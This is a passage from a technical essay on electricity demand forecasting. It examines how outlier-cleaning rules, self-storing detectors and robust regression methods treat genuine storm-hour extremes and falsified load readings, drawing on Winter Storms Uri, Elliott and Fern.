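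Tampering becomes the leading explanation only with the last two findings, the backup and the access log. The first three findings raised its odds about 15-fold, while the last two together raised them about 900-fold, bringing the probability of tampering to 93%. The log shows which account was used but not who used it, since an intruder may have stolen the password.

The conclusion would have been the opposite if the log had instead shown that a named engineer made the change under a signed work order. Suppose the probability of that finding was 0.5 if the change was accidental and 0.02 if it was tampering. The odds of tampering would then have fallen from 1:3.7 to about 1:92, and a botched correction would have been the most likely explanation.

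The starting assumption matters just as much. If only one spike in 100,000 were tampering instead of one in 1,000, the same five findings would give a probability of tampering of about 12%. The utility would still have good reason to lock the account and question its owner. It could also check the backup against generation and imports, then restore the 41 altered hours from it without waiting for the answer.

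## What is lost when real extremes are cleaned out of the history?

A utility cannot investigate every odd value as closely as that winter spike, so software usually screens the archive and replaces whatever its rules flag. This works well for zeros and impossible spikes. But a rule based only on a value's size can also remove genuine extremes, and those hours may be the only evidence of how much power customers use in the worst weather.

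### Two rules and one storm hour

Suppose an area's demand has never exceeded 52 gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW) and is between 38 and 42 GW in half of all hours. A winter storm then pushes demand to 58 GW for one hour, and every meter is working correctly.

EIA's rule, as Ruggles and colleagues described it in 2020, sets the threshold at 1.5 times the past maximum. With a past maximum of 52 GW, the threshold is $1.5 \times 52 = 78$ GW, so the rule keeps the storm hour.

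Another rule uses the interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the values. Here it is $42 - 38 = 4$ GW. The rule flags anything more than three interquartile ranges above the top of that band:

$$42 + 3 \times 4 = 54 \text{ GW}$$

This rule removes the storm hour. Demand in a cold climate has a long upper tail, because heating load keeps climbing as the temperature falls. If demand followed a normal distribution instead, an hour would cross the rule's threshold only about once a century. The utility would have had no warning of the problem, because the old record was 52 GW and the rule had never removed a high value before the storm.

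Removing hours because their demand was high also biases the hours that remain. Suppose the storm brought five hours at 0°F, with demand of 52, 53, 55, 57 and 58 GW, an average of 55 GW. The rule deletes the top three and leaves an average of 52.5 GW, so a model fitted to the remaining hours would forecast 2.5 GW too little at that temperature. Removing hours at random would also leave less data, but it would not bias the average.

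EIA is cautious about high values because rare peaks strongly affect planning. In Ruggles and colleagues' planning model, the system had to meet demand in every hour, so it was sized for the highest hour in three years. If the hours above 54 GW were removed, such a model would produce a system at least 4 GW too small for the storm.

By the same reasoning, a false peak is expensive, and EIA's rule would accept any false reading below 78 GW. Even so, the rule's leniency seems to have little effect on planning. Ruggles and colleagues ran their planning model on nearly raw data and on data cleaned by two methods, EIA's and their own, which is stricter. Huge false peaks in the nearly raw data led to greatly oversized systems for the western grid and the country as a whole. The two cleaned versions gave similar results, with many capacities less than 5% apart and only one more than 10% apart. The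 comparison used regional and national totals, in which a moderate error at one small authority has little effect, so it is weaker evidence about planning for a single area.

Under the rule as described in 2020, a single false reading of 77 GW could have raised the threshold to 115.5 GW. The threshold is still 1.5 times a maximum, but EIA now specifies that maximum for each authority, according to its *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026). EIA starts from the highest historical demand, leaves out likely anomalies and, where possible, compares the result with monthly peaks that authorities report separately to the federal energy regulator.

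As a last resort, EIA now replaces a flagged value with the authority's latest available daily average instead of zero. When an authority sends a corrected figure, EIA recalculates the published totals, so a mistaken replacement need not be permanent.

### Real hours that a rule flagged by mistake

Ruggles and colleagues documented some values that their own screening rules had wrongly flagged. When they reran the rules on the cleaned data, they found 11 hours in which the replacement was almost identical to the original value and the same rule flagged it again, which showed that the original had been reasonable.

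All 11 were peaks or troughs of the daily cycle during large, rapid changes in the weather. The rule responsible relies on a 48-hour median. If a cold front lifts demand from 40 to 50 GW within a few hours, that median stays near 40 GW until the cold hours fill about half of the window. Until then, a real morning peak looks far too high.

The 11 hours did no harm because the replacements matched the originals, and they were under 2% of the 671 hours that the rule flagged. But 11 is a minimum count of the rule's mistakes, because the check could reveal a false flag only if the replacement was close to the original. These replacements were close because the method relies heavily on the hours just before and after the gap. If the rule had removed an entire cold morning, the replacements might have been too low, passed the second screening and left no sign of the mistake.

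Longer gaps are harder to fill. Ruggles and colleagues tested the replacements by hiding good values and comparing the two. For Texas, the replacements were off by an average of 3.8% in gaps of one or two hours and 5.3% in longer ones. The hidden values came from random hours, mostly with ordinary weather, so the error could be larger in record cold.

Catalyst Cooperative uses a different method, which fills each year's gaps separately to save computer memory. Its estimate for a record-cold hour in January can therefore use other areas' demand during the same storm, if the screening kept those areas' readings, but not data from a similar cold spell in another year.

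### When a detector stores its own forecast

Some detectors replace a suspicious reading with a forecast from the very model that found it suspicious. Mohammadi, Aflaki and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-Based Cyber-Attack Detection Model for Smart Grids*, describe a detector that works this way:

1. It forecasts demand for the current hour.
2. It divides the gap between the reading and the forecast by the forecast.
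3. It checks whether the result is an outlier compared with earlier gaps.
4. It adds an accepted reading to the store of legitimate data, and replaces a rejected one with the forecast.

The New England detector from Luo's group also substitutes its own forecasts. Both substitutions are meant to keep false readings from damaging later forecasts.

A detector that checks readings against a model's forecast can reject a correct reading when the forecast is wrong. Suppose a model was trained on little data from extreme cold and forecasts 50 GW for an hour during a winter storm. The reading of 58 GW is 16% higher, so a detector that allows gaps of up to 10% rejects it and stores 50 GW. When the utility retrains the model, the stored value matches the old forecast, so it can't correct the model's error.

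In a least-squares regression, adding a value that lies exactly on the fitted curve to the same history leaves every coefficient unchanged, because the value's residual is zero. The model will forecast 50 GW in the next such storm, the detector will reject the true reading again, and the history will never contain evidence that the forecast was wrong. The artificial zero residuals also reduce the model's apparent error, so a detector that bases its threshold on recent errors becomes slightly stricter.

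Suppose a utility instead keeps the true readings and forecasts demand at 0°F by averaging all past hours at that temperature. Before a storm, it has four such hours, each at 50 GW. The storm adds ten hours at 58 GW, which raises the average to about 55.7 GW. If demand reaches 58 GW again in the next storm, the forecast will be about 2.3 GW too low, instead of 8 GW too low with the storm readings removed.

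An hour-ahead detector can wrongly reject one true reading after another within a single night. If it replaces a true reading of 58 GW with 50, it bases its next forecast on 50, so the next true reading also looks too high. The models that Mohammadi and colleagues tested use the previous 14 hours of demand, so one replaced reading could affect many later forecasts. Their experiment could not have shown how the detector behaves in severe cold, because the data came from Johor, Malaysia, close to the equator.

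The detector protects against poisoning by rejecting readings far from the forecast, so it also replaces true ones. It rejects an intruder's false 58 GW and a storm's real 58 GW alike. To tell them apart, it needs information from outside the model, such as demand in neighboring areas. Ruggles and colleagues' replacements are safer in this respect because they depend partly on other authorities' readings, which also rise in a widespread cold spell.

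### Forecasts that were too low in Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott, which swept across most of the United States just before Christmas 2022, shows how badly forecasts can fail at the cold end of the demand curve. Grid operators usually aim for errors of no more than 3%. S&P Global (2023) collected much larger ones:

| Grid operator | Peak | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Power Pool (SPP), central states | Storm peaks | 9% |
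| PJM, Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest | December 23 | 8% |
| PJM | December 24 | 9% |
| MISO, Midwest and parts of the South | December 23 | 5.5% |
| ERCOT, Texas | December 22 | 8% |
| ERCOT | December 23 | 4% |

These forecasts were too low. PJM gave its error for December 23 as 8%, but S&P Global reports a forecast of 127,000 MW and a peak of 140,500 MW, a difference of about 10%.

*December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023), the report of a joint inquiry by FERC and NERC, describes the same pattern across the region. The day-ahead forecasts for December 23 were too low by a combined 17,773 MW, or 6.8% on average, and the worst was 11.6% too low. Several operators in the Southeast had to cut off a total of more than 5,000 MW of customer demand. Better forecasts alone would not have prevented the shortages, because 90,500 MW of generation was also unexpectedly unavailable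 at the worst point.

Several operators blamed a lack of similar days in their records. SPP told S&P Global that it had faced "extreme wind chill without adequate historical data." It added that its models may also have accounted for snow and ice, which would have lowered demand but never came. MISO found no December day in its history with temperatures close to those expected on December 23. In parts of PJM's territory, the temperature fell 29°F in 12 hours, breaking the 2014 record of 22°F, and the drop came on a Friday before a holiday weekend. PJM said this combination was new to its model.

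New England's operator forecast its peak accurately. A spokesperson could not give a definite reason, but noted that the region relies less on electric heating. Its temperatures may also have been closer to normal, which would have given its software more past data to use.

FERC attributed the errors mainly to weather forecasts that missed the actual lows and to models that had no recent examples of such cold on a holiday weekend. In Texas, however, ERCOT (2023) attributed its error mainly to a software update that counted the usual holiday drop in demand twice. When staff saw that the forecasts were obviously too low, they switched to models from outside vendors, which were less sophisticated and also underestimated demand. The cold front also arrived several hours early.

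Elliott is evidence of how little data on extreme cold some operators have, but not that screening rules caused bad forecasts, since none of these explanations mentions data cleaning. If a history contains only three comparable days, a rule that removes one of them discards a third of the utility's data on such weather.

### Forecasts that were too high in Winter Storm Fern

Forecasts erred in the opposite direction during Winter Storm Fern in late January 2026. On January 22, PJM forecast a peak of about 147 GW for the morning of January 27, which would have broken its winter record of 144 GW. Micek (2026), in a news report for S&P Global, noted that MISO also expected a record. Monitoring Analytics' *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, shows that PJM's hourly load stayed below 140 GW throughout the storm. The forecast for January 27 was therefore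 at least 5% too high. Because it was made five days ahead, its error is not directly comparable with the day-ahead errors during Elliott.

According to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), one reason was that the effective temperature, which takes wind into account, was 6°F higher on January 27 than PJM had forecast. PJM had added about 2 GW to its demand forecast because it expected that day to be 2°F colder than the day of the previous record. At that rate of 1 GW per degree, a 6°F error would account for about 6 GW of a gap of at least 7 GW. This estimate is rough because demand does not change by the same amount with every degree.

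The other reason was that schools and government offices closed. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools usually announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., a few hours before demand peaks. PJM also receives no standard list of closures and finds it hard to estimate their effect in megawatts. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) explains lower demand in Texas in much the same way: clouds kept some areas slightly warmer than expected, and many schools and businesses closed.

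The temperature error is not a reason to remove extreme hours from the history, because even a perfect demand curve predicts the wrong demand when given the wrong temperature. The closures are a more serious objection to keeping those hours. The recorded demand was correct, but many customers were not behaving normally that day.

### True readings that can mislead a model

If a utility keeps the data from Storm Fern as ordinary January weekdays, a model may underestimate how much power people use in similar cold when schools and offices are open. Outages worsen the underestimate because they lower demand. Micek reported that the storm had left nearly 800,000 customers across the country without electricity.

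Texas has a clearer example in the load shedding during Winter Storm Uri, which ERCOT compared with Elliott:

| | Uri, 2021 | Elliott, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Low in Dallas | −2°F | 11°F |
| Low in Austin | 7°F | 15°F |
| Highest recorded hourly demand | 69,812 MW | 73,910 MW |
| Estimated peak if nobody had lost power | 76,819 MW | Not needed |

In the raw record, the colder storm has the lower peak. Some of the difference may come from growth in demand between the two winters, but most of it comes from suppressed demand, so a model trained on the raw record would learn the wrong response to cold.

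So there is a good case for cleaning even correct readings, but cleaning them by size alone would be a mistake. The interquartile rule would remove a storm hour for its very high demand, even though every customer had power, and keep an hour in which operators had cut demand to an ordinary level. EIA's rule would also miss the second hour, because it flags low values only when they are zero or negative.

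### What studies of outlier removal have measured

Several studies have found that cleaning makes forecasts more accurate, but most of their results are averages over all hours. *Electrical Load Forecast by Means of LSTM* (2021), from the Politecnico di Milano, is a careful example. The researchers trained a neural network on a year of quarter-hourly demand from an Italian industrial site and tested it on the following year. They cleaned the training data in different ways but left the test data unchanged. Removing difficult hours from the test data would have reduced the measured error even if the forecasts had not improved.

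One study compared four treatments of a plant's data: no cleaning, removing holidays and shutdowns, removing errors that the plant's manager had identified, and replacing statistical outliers. Replacing outliers worked best. Compared with no cleaning, it reduced the average error by 19.8% and the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight, by 36%.

Surprisingly, an automatic test did better than the manager's knowledge of what had gone wrong. This may be because the outlier method replaced values, keeping all 358 training examples, while the other two cleaning methods deleted some. The study therefore compares replacement with deletion as much as it compares ways of finding errors.

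The result may not carry over to a city in a storm. At the factory, most of the odd values were holidays, shutdowns and faults. The outlier test compares each quarter-hour of the week with the same quarter-hour in the other weeks of the year, without accounting for temperature, and replaces outliers with the median. In the 58 GW example, it would probably replace the storm hour with about 40 GW, the typical demand for that time of the week.

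Karnick, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of outlier detection techniques on time-series forecasting accuracy*, tested five outlier detectors with three kinds of neural network on demand data from Germany, France, Spain and Italy. They also found that handling outliers reduced the root mean square error. Sobhani's test on a US substation, described earlier, had a similar result.

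The average forecast error can fall while forecasts for the coldest hours get worse. If cleaning reduced the error from 3.0% to 2.9% in 8,700 ordinary hours but raised it from 5% to 13% in the 60 coldest, the average for the year would still fall, from 3.01% to 2.97%. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for federal and Texas regulators, told S&P Global that average percentage error is "wholly inappropriate" for judging forecasts, because what matters is the size of the misses.

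Akouemo Kengmo Kenfack's dissertation is an exception because it reported forecast errors on unusual days separately, but it may have compared the forecasts with cleaned data. The evidence that cleaning helps is therefore fairly good for ordinary hours but weak for extremes.

### Ways to keep extreme hours usable

Suppose that at 0°F customers wanted 58 GW, but operators had cut off 8 GW of demand, so the meters correctly recorded 50. The utility could treat this hour in several ways:

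| Treatment | What the model trains on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it as an ordinary hour | 50 GW at 0°F | Forecasts in the cold are too low |
| Delete it | Nothing | No evidence about such cold |
| Flag it and keep the original | Depends on the model's purpose | Someone has to decide how to use it |
| Correct it for unserved demand | About 58 GW at 0°F | The estimate may be wrong |
| Use a separate model for extremes | This hour and a few others like it | Very little data |

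Deleting a bad reading is the simplest option and is better than training on a figure known to be misleading, but it often removes more than the bad hour. Many models need an unbroken run of recent readings, so the Milan researchers removed the whole week whenever they had to remove an entire day. A utility that did the same after a three-day storm would also lose at least four days of good data.

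Flagging lets users choose which value to use. For example, a user of Catalyst Cooperative's data who disagrees with a flag can restore the original value. But a forecaster would also want to know what happened, such as "customers cut off" or "schools closed," which Catalyst's codes do not record. With that information, a planner could use the estimated 58 GW to decide how much capacity to build, while an engineer studying how the grid performed that night could use the 50 GW it actually delivered.

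A flag can also be a variable in the model. For closures, a forecaster could add a term $k_6 C_t$ to the vanilla model, where $C_t$ is 1 when schools and offices are closed and 0 otherwise. The regression would then estimate the effect of closures separately from that of the cold, provided the history includes cold days with and without closures. PJM could prepare one forecast with closures and one without, because it would still not know at 1 p.m. whether schools will close.

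Correcting for unserved demand is the only treatment that tries to recover how much power customers would have used. ERCOT's estimate for Winter Storm Uri is a back-cast, made by running a demand model on past weather. It is much closer to true demand than the recorded figure, but training on it can create the same feedback loop as in detectors that store their own forecasts. If the model underestimates demand in extreme cold, the back-cast will too, and retraining on it will reinforce the error.

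Measurements from the storm itself give a better estimate of the missing demand. Suppose the lines that operators disconnected normally carry 6.5 GW on a January morning, and the lines that stayed on were running 23% above normal. The missing demand was then about $6.5 \times 1.23 = 8$ GW. This estimate may still be off because operators try to spare lines that serve hospitals and other critical customers, whose demand may respond differently to cold. The utility should therefore store the correction beside the original reading and record how it made the estimate.

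A separate model for extreme weather keeps thousands of mild hours from dominating the fit, but whether it helps depends on how wrong the general model is. In the earlier example of 30 cold hours from three nights, the average was uncertain by about 2.5%. A separate model is probably better if the general model is off by 8% in such cold, but probably worse if the general model is off by only 1%. A model fitted to so few hours is also easier to poison, so each of those hours is worth checking against outside records.

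Separate models do not always add much. During Elliott, ERCOT's special wind power forecast, which allowed for ice on the turbines, was only slightly lower than its normal one. ERCOT instead chose a more cautious version of the normal forecast. A utility can do the same with demand by planning for more than the model's central forecast whenever the expected temperature is colder than almost any in its history.

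## Does training that tolerates bad data make the cause irrelevant?

A utility could also keep the odd values in its historical data and use robust training, which limits how much values far from the general pattern influence the model. If a false reading barely changes the forecast, the utility doesn't have to decide whether an intruder or a broken meter produced it.

Training that tolerates bad data works very well against large, scattered errors. In one of their 2022 tests, Luo and colleagues altered 5% of the hours in two years of training data and increased the average change from 50% to 200%. The MAPE of ordinary linear regression rose from 5.3% to 10.0%, while all three robust methods stayed between 5.2% and 5.3%. Missing and flagged hours made up less than 3% of the US demand data, so a utility whose only problem is broken meters could often get a good forecast without finding the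 cause.

These methods identify a bad hour by its large residual, but a real cold snap can also produce a large residual.

### Fitting the middle instead of the average

Absolute-error regression, also called L1 regression, minimizes the sum of the sizes of the residuals instead of the sum of their squares:

$$\min \sum_t |y_t - \hat y_t|$$

For hours with identical conditions, a model trained to minimize squared errors predicts the average reading, while one trained to minimize absolute errors predicts the median. Suppose four true readings are 9,800, 9,900, 10,000 and 10,100 MW, and a fifth reading of 15,000 MW is false. The average is 10,960 MW and the median is 10,000 MW. If the false reading were 50,000 MW, the average would rise to 17,960 MW and the median would not change. The median stops protecting against false readings when most of the readings are false, because it is then a false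 reading itself.

*Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018) describes an L1 version of the vanilla model. Hong and his coauthors found no ready-made software for a model with hundreds of coefficients, so they wrote the fit as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. The L1 model outperformed the study's two other robust models, which used iterative reweighting.

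Iterative reweighting keeps the squared errors but gives suspicious hours less weight. The classic version is Huber's method, which Jiao and colleagues set out in their 2019 paper:

1. Fit an ordinary regression and calculate the residuals $r_t$.
2. Estimate their normal spread as $\hat\sigma = \text{median}|r_t| / 0.6745$, which equals the standard deviation if the residuals follow a normal distribution.
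3. Give an hour full weight if its residual is within $1.345\hat\sigma$, and a weight of $1.345\hat\sigma/|r_t|$ if it is larger.
4. Refit with these weights, and repeat from step 2 until the coefficients settle.

With the constant at its compromise value of 1.345, the method is 95% as efficient as ordinary regression on clean, normally distributed data, although it reduces the weight of about 18% of the hours. The bisquare function, another common choice, lowers the weight to zero once residuals reach about $4.7\hat\sigma$.

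Jiao and colleagues found that Huber's method performs poorly when an attack makes the residuals far from normal. Their modified version drops $\hat\sigma$ and, in every round, reduces the weight of a fixed share of hours, those with the largest residuals. With a suitable share, its error on the GEFCom2012 data was much lower than the original method's when the attack covered many hours or changed the readings a lot. The advantage was smaller when the attack lowered the readings.

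Someone has to choose that share in advance. If a utility sets it at 20% and only 1% of the hours are false, at least 95% of the hours given less weight are true. Jiao, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression*, therefore estimate the share of contaminated data first and then remove about that many hours. VandenHeuvel, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks*, also choose the cutoff from the data, and found that this worked much better than fixed settings. They say the main challenge is to remove as many outliers as possible while keeping enough clean data for the regression.

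### How a storm hour loses its weight

The support vector model that Luo and colleagues proposed in 2022 discounts unusual hours much more sharply. It starts with an L1 regression and takes the absolute residual $\gamma_i$ of each hour. It then compares that residual with the median one, $\tilde\gamma$:

$$\beta_i = e^{-|u_i|}, \qquad u_i = \frac{|\gamma_i-\tilde\gamma|}{\text{MED}}$$

MED is the median of $|\gamma_i-\tilde\gamma|$, the typical distance between an hour's residual and the median residual. The model then fits a curve using each of the vanilla model's 289 variables and its square. Like other support vector models, it ignores small residuals, but it also multiplies each hour's contribution by that hour's weight $\beta_i$.

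Suppose the median residual is 2% and MED is 1%. If demand in one hour of a real storm is 9% away from the fitted value, then $u = (9-2)/1 = 7$ and the weight is $e^{-7}$, or about 0.001. A false reading with the same residual gets the same weight. Thirty such storm hours together count for less than 3% of one hour with a median residual, so the storm has almost no effect on the fit.

Operators do see misses of this size. Sotkiewicz's presentation on PJM's performance during Winter Storm Elliott lists a forecast of 119,745 MW for 8 a.m. on December 24, 2022, made early the previous morning. It was 8.6% too low, an error that would get a weight of about 0.001 in the example. The residual in training would probably be smaller, because a model trained on past data uses actual temperatures instead of forecast ones.

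The table compares the influence of an hour whose residual is 9% or 50% with that of an hour at the median residual of 2%. For L1 regression, it uses the weights that would produce the same fit with squared errors. For the 2022 model, it shows only the weight $\beta$.

| Method | 9% residual | 50% residual |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1 | 1 |
| Huber's method | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Bisquare reweighting | 0.35 | 0 |
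| L1 regression | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Weighted support vector model | 0.001 | Practically 0 |

The 2022 model also gives peaks less weight than these percentages suggest, because it measures residuals in units of load. If demand is normally 10,000 MW, the median residual in the example is 200 MW and MED is 100 MW. A 4% error is 400 MW at normal demand, which gets a weight of 0.14, but 560 MW at a peak of 14,000 MW, which gets a weight of 0.03.

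Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some unattacked hours may not get large weights, because the function falls quickly at first. By the definition of MED, half of all hours have a weight of about 0.37 or less, even in a clean history. An hour that the L1 regression fits exactly also loses weight, since its residual of zero is two units from the median. On average this does little harm, as the model's error without an attack was 5.38%, compared with 5.22% for ordinary regression.

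### Accuracy under attack

In the 2022 attacks described earlier, which raised the load in the altered hours by 50% on average, ordinary regression had already failed with 40% of the hours altered. The robust methods lasted longer:

| Share of hours altered | Bisquare reweighting | L1 regression | Weighted support vector model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
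| 50% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 21.9% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 29.2% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 35.3% | 31.2% | 19.3% |
| 90% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 32.1% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the earlier robust models cannot forecast accurately once an attack affects more than about 40% of the data. The exact threshold depends on the attack. L1 regression was still accurate at 50% in this test, but its error reached 9.6% when the average increase was 75%.

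The new model also did well in an attack that lowered 70% of New England's readings by 30% on average. Its error for the region was 4.9%, compared with 9.4% for L1 regression and 19.1% for ordinary regression. Its errors for single zones in the GEFCom2012 data varied more, ranging from 7.0% to 18.4% under the same kind of attack, excluding the two industrial zones.

The method's main weakness is an attack that changes readings by similar percentages. With 70% of the hours raised by 50% on average, the model's error was 6.6% when the standard deviation of the changes was 150 percentage points and 9.6% when it was 50 points. At 25 points the error was 28.3%, hardly better than ordinary regression's 32.4%. Most altered readings are then wrong by a similar percentage, so the initial L1 regression fits them and the weight function gives less weight to the true readings, as if they were outliers.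 Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the error stays below 10% under an attack of this size therefore holds only when the changes vary widely.

Smaller changes can also do more harm than larger ones. When the researchers lowered 40% of the readings by 20%, the new model's error was 6.9%. When they lowered the same share by 60%, the error was 6.2%, probably because the training gave nearly no weight to readings that far off. When they altered every hour by a random amount, with an average increase of 10%, all five models had errors between 8.3% and 8.9%, so robust training made almost no difference. Luo and colleagues suggest combining it with attack detection.

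### Treating outliers as a separate part of the reading

A newer method tries to discount false readings without discarding good ones. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, call it SARM. It splits each reading $y_i$ into a fitted value $\hat y_i$, ordinary noise and an outlier part $z_i$, which should be zero for most hours. The fit minimizes

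$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i-z_i)^2 + \delta\sum_i\left|\frac{z_i}{y_i-\hat y_i}\right|$$

For a large outlier, $z_i$ is nearly the whole residual, so the ratio is close to 1. The second sum therefore roughly counts the outliers, and an enormous outlier adds little more to it than a large one.

SARM leaves a reading unchanged if its residual $r$ is no larger than $\sqrt\delta$. Otherwise, it replaces the reading during fitting with the fitted value plus $\delta/r$. In their simulations, Song and Wang set $\delta$ to six times the variance of the ordinary noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 3%, adjustment begins at a residual of about 7%. SARM would then change a storm-hour reading from 9% above the fitted value to 6% above it, and a false reading from 50% above to about 1% above.

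This gradual adjustment is meant to prevent swamping, in which outliers pull the first fit so far off that good readings look bad and the method throws them out. It discounts readings from a moderate storm less than the 2022 weight function does. But SARM shrinks the largest deviations by the greatest proportion, even when they are real. Demand that is truly 20% above the fitted value would enter the fit as only 2.7% above it.

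Song and Wang assume that every outlier is larger than any ordinary error. In one of their main simulations, the outliers averaged 12 times the standard deviation of the noise, which would be 36% in the example. An intruder who raised readings by 5% would violate the assumption.

They also tested a two-stage version under the New England attacks mentioned earlier. It first fits the strongest combinations of variables, then uses the result as a starting point for the full model. Without an attack, its average error over ten regional series was 4.10%, practically the same as the vanilla model's. They plotted the errors under attack but didn't tabulate them, and concluded that the method makes forecasts substantially more robust.

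### Small changes to the coldest hours

At the cold end of the demand curve, a limit of 40% or 50% false data has to be measured against the cold hours alone, not the whole archive. An intruder is unlikely to alter half of an archive unnoticed, but in a two-year history with 30 hours of extreme cold, altering 16 of them would make most of the evidence about such weather false while changing less than 0.1% of the data.

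Even a minority can do damage if the changes are small. Suppose an intruder raises 10 of the 30 readings, and a single hour's random error is typically 4.4%, as in the earlier example:

| Increase in the 10 hours | Rise in the average of all 30 | Rise in the median of all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7% | About 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | About 2.6% |

Using the median removes about four fifths of the damage from the crude attack but only one fifth from the subtle one. A regression also uses data from milder hours, so the exact figures would differ, but readings that overlap with normal variation keep most of their influence.

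Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) made the same criticism in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, noting that most robust methods deal only with extremely high or low values and may not remedy better disguised attacks. They instead trained a neural network on both clean data and copies they had deliberately altered, so that it would still forecast the next day's average load when the past week's readings were false.

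That helps against live attacks that resemble the simulated ones, but not against poisoned historical data, because the training starts from data that the engineers believe is clean.

### Does the weather already explain the extremes?

Defenders of robust training rightly point out that storm hours need not lose weight, because an hour is down-weighted for a large residual and high demand alone does not produce one. If a model that uses temperature as an input predicts 12,740 MW and customers use 13,000, the residual is 2% of the reading and the hour keeps its full weight. If an intruder writes 13,000 MW into a mild evening when the model predicts 10,000, the residual is about 23% and the reading gets little weight. Where this works, the model keeps true extremes and rejects false ones without anyone investigating the cause.

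It works only if the model fits well in extreme weather, and the evidence for that is mixed. Abubakkar and colleagues used Texas electricity demand to test two existing neural networks that both take weather data as input. One, a transformer, had an error of 1.41% overall and 1.30% in extreme events. The other, an LSTM, had an error of 2.20% overall and 4.30% in extreme events. In California, *Reliable Grid Forecasting* found only a weak link between temperature and the size of the error, which grew by about 24 MW for each additional degree Celsius.

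Record cold is a harder test because the model has to extend its curve beyond most of its data. During Winter Storm Uri, temperatures in Texas fell about 8°C (14°F) below the threshold that *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* uses to define a cold snap. The vanilla model also doesn't account for wind or school closures, which affected demand during Winter Storms Elliott and Fern.

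Robust training can prevent a model from correcting a poor fit in cold weather. Suppose a temperature curve fitted mostly to mild hours is 9% too low in a severe storm. Robust training gives the storm hours less weight because their residuals are large, so they cannot raise the curve, and the next fit is still too low. Ordinary regression squares the residuals, which gives these hours more influence.

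A more flexible curve could fit the storm readings, because few other hours at that temperature would pull it away from them. But it would fit an intruder's readings at that temperature just as closely. The utility has to decide how much to trust its coldest hours, and it can't decide that from the size of their residuals.

### Giving difficult hours more weight

Some researchers do the opposite and give extra weight to the cases a model predicts worst. This is one form of distributionally robust optimization, which aims for good performance even if the mix of cases changes. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) tested it on a simulated regression in which one input behaved differently in the top 5% of its range, much as demand might in extreme cold. Weighting difficult cases more heavily reduced the large errors but slightly increased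 the average error.

This would put the most weight on the worst readings in a history with broken meters. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which such training became unstable when the data contained outliers. *DORO* (2021) proposes a compromise that ignores the hardest cases as probable outliers, then emphasizes the hardest of the rest.

The user has to set the fraction of the data that DORO ignores. In a two-year hourly history, 1% is 175 hours. If only 50 readings were false and a storm had left 30 accurate readings with 9% residuals, the storm hours would probably be among the 175. A lower fraction would keep them in the training data, but to choose it the utility would need to know how many of its large residuals were errors.

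### The missing test on storm hours

None of the comparisons on attacked load histories described here reports a separate error for storm hours. Luo and colleagues reported errors averaged over the whole test year, as did Song and Wang. The code published by VandenHeuvel and colleagues, DanielVandH's *ALTS*, includes attacks that raise demand, lower it or ramp it up and down, but lists no separate test on peaks. Nie, Che and colleagues designed a robust model for peaks in *Forecasting peak electric load*, but every ordinary day has a peak, so good accuracy on that task may not carry over to a record storm.

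An annual average could easily hide this problem too. If robust training added eight percentage points to the error in 30 storm hours, the MAPE for the year would rise by only 0.03 points, which is half the gap between ordinary regression and the 2022 model on clean data, averaged over 18 zones. A simple, direct test would be to train both models on a history with verified storm readings and compare their errors in a later storm.

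Discounting a true reading is sometimes right, as with the hours of load shedding during Winter Storm Uri. But the same rule could also discount the record demand of the evening before, with no explanation in either case.

Robust training also leaves the intruder with access to the archive and able to switch to smaller changes. The low weights still show which hours to investigate. In a two-day stretch that Luo and colleagues plotted, 11 altered hours had weights very close to zero.

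A planner could also forecast ordinary demand with a robust model and fit a separate statistical model to its largest residuals, to estimate how far demand might exceed the forecast in a storm. Those residuals would include meter errors, falsified readings and real peaks, and the planner would have to tell them apart to decide how much spare capacity to build.
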